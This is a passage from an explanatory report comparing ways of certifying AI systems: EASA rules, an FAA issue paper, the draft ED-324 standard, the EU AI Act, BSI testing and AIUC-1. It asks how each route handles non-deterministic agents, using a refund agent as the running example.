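EASA also sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either watches from a distance or isn't involved. A refund agent that pays up to 200 euros unsupervised is closest to Level 3.

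In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, but leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for a later extension. Language models wouldn't qualify whether they are treated as generative AI or as hybrid AI, which is how Waller classes them in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The proposal is not in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

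EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that the draft also covers language models. The draft would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance.

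The draft uses the operating conditions declared by the applicant as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace an answer to a rule can at least check that the system gave it under those conditions. This could remove one of the main obstacles for a rented model, although the detailed objectives may be stricter than the opening chapters suggest. The concept paper is also not binding, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

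The blog post describes another proposal, "shadow operations", that the shop could copy at once. A system processes real situations without acting on them, and the developers collect the results. The refund agent could propose a decision on each live request for a month while employees still decided every case. The shop would then have results for real customers' opening messages without risking any money.

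Language models may enter aviation sooner as tools for staff. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an unverified output in safety-related work, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. An EASA (2025) event included a Lufthansa project on a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, which might or might not need approval depending on how mechanics use it. The shop could apply the same distinction to the refund agent by having an employee check the order and policy before approving each refund, since reading only the agent's summary wouldn't be independent verification.

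### The Collins cruise-level network

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. If existing methods don't fit a new design, the FAA and the applicant agree on suitable evidence in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, which employs one of them, did this for a small neural network.

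The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because mistakes have limited consequences. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the software is at Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results showing that it met its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that accepts this kind of evidence for the function. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't give the accuracy figures or the number of tests.

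DO-178C requires structural coverage, which fails for neural networks, only at Levels A to C. At Level D, developers have to show that their tests cover the high-level requirements, and a network can meet that objective in much the same way as other software. The Collins case therefore shows that the FAA will accept a learned component where structural coverage isn't required. It doesn't show that test results can replace structural coverage, or what should replace it at Level C and above.

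The cruise-level network is also unusually easy to grade, because testers can presumably run the old algorithm on any input and compare the two answers. EASA's guidance on networks that imitate a slower model relies on the same idea and requires applicants to record the slower model's accuracy. No algorithm gives the correct response to every refund request, so the vendor needs graders with measured error rates.

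For future applications, the FAA has described six characteristics on which applicants should base requirements and evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much its output changes after a small change to the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

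These six suit a rented model better than EASA's approach does, because a vendor can measure most of them without knowing how the provider trained the model. But none of them measures how much the output varies when the input stays the same.

This omission makes sense for the networks that regulators have considered so far. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the outputs of machine-learning systems are neither random nor unpredictable, and that a model responds consistently to similar inputs. That doesn't hold for the refund agent, so applicants seeking to certify such an agent would themselves have to propose repeated runs or fresh random samples.

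### The joint standard is still a draft

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, and the industry wants a similar common standard for machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, the American SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

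The committee had previously aimed for June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation to the FAA, says the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use, up to Level C, so a language model wouldn't qualify. EUROCAE plans a separate document on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

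The draft also treats randomness much as DO-178C does. According to the 2025 presentation, a deployed model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The committee still allows for errors, since it equates safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late for its own rules.

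### The EU AI Act and other general rules

Outside aviation, the most detailed legal duties come from the AI Act, which applies its strictest rules to high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses whether people can get credit. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides which customers may pay by instalments could be.

Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. R2 has roughly this form, with a success rate of 85% fixed before testing. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act allows a system to fail some of the time, but it doesn't specify a failure rate, a confidence level or a number of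 runs, so one provider could test 50 requests and another 5,000.

Providers assess most kinds of system on the high-risk list themselves, but some biometric systems need an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, similar to the refund agent's rule that results lapse when the model changes.

These duties have not yet taken effect. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, an amendment moved the date for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

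Harmonised European standards should eventually make the duties more concrete. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025, and it proposed the postponement partly because they were late.

International standards don't fill the gap yet. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, from 2020, gives guidance on testing AI systems, including metamorphic tests and neuron coverage, but as a technical report it contains no requirements that a certifier could enforce. ISO 22440, on AI and functional safety, was still a draft in June 2026 and will include an appendix on approving AI tools, according to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026). Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers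 how a company manages AI, so a certified company could still sell an agent that often makes mistakes.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The refund agent's vendor could read these disclosures before choosing a model, but they wouldn't help show that the agent meets R2 or R3.

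### BSI's test for language-model applications

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One of them tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. Biometric Update reports that BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, how toxic they are, and how good the summaries are. The test includes the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards.

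BSI is right to test the finished application, but these measures all concern text, so they can't show whether an agent completed an action such as paying a refund. Biometric Update doesn't mention a number of runs, a tolerated failure rate or a retesting interval, so a buyer should ask for all three.

The customer receives an independent evaluation of the application's results, strengths and weaknesses. BSI's certificate and "Mark of Trust" come with a different scheme, which assesses how well a company manages a product's risks. The mark on a vendor's website doesn't show that BSI has measured how often the agent answers correctly. The remaining scheme prepares biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act. BSI can't issue the official certificates yet because it is waiting to be designated.

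### AIUC-1 and the company behind it

AIUC-1 is a certificate specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. The controls cover risks such as unauthorised actions and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. An outside auditor examines the vendor's evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

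Quarterly tests are more useful for an agent than an annual audit alone, but the refund agent's vendor could change its model the day after a test and sell the new version for almost three months before the next one. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He doesn't say how many runs the tests use or what failure rate they allow. The number of runs matters because even if 20 attacks all fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is still about 14%.

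AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify. The vendor also decides which tools, data and uses the audit covers. The refund agent's certificate could therefore cover a version that only answers questions, while the shop uses one that pays out money. In some areas that require judgement, a vendor can satisfy the controls with documents alone.

Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Vendors also choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, who want to be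 hired again.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This incentive does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures and to harm that leads to a claim. If the refund agent wrongly denied 500 customers refunds of 20 euros each, few of them would sue, and AIUC might never hear about it. An insurer can also protect itself from a risky agent by charging more or excluding certain losses instead of refusing the certificate. The founders' argument would be much stronger if AIUC published its test results alongside the claims it later paid.

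The routes differ most in what they certify, and none of them specifies in public how many runs an agent needs:

| Route | What it certifies | Main evidence | Treatment of non-determinism |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | A learned component in an aviation system | Operating conditions, data, training records, performance on fresh data, robustness | Limits errors on new inputs, for a fixed model |
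| FAA issue paper | One function, such as Collins's cruise-level advice | Evidence agreed for each project | Expected error and confidence, but no measure of variation on the same input |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | A supervised model that doesn't change in use, up to Level C | Development records and performance at agreed thresholds | Treats the deployed model as either correct or incorrect |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and a declared accuracy | Accepts failure rates, but sets no rate or number of runs |
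| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Audit of the management system | Doesn't measure the agent's behaviour |
| BSI's language-model test | A finished application | Scores for the quality of its text | Number of runs not reported |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and uses chosen by the vendor | Annual audit and quarterly technical tests | Regular retests, but number of runs not reported |
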